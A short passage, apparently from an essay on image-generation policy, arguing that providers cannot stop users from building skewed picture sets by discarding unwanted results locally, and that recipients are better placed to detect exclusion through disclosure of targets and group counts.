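Providers can do little to stop this. "A male doctor" is an ordinary request, and blocking it would also stop people who use such prompts to balance a set. With selection, the user sends only "a doctor" and discards the unwanted pictures on their own computer, where the provider can't see the target. Those who receive the finished set are best placed to detect exclusion, provided the user has to disclose the target and the number of pictures from each group.
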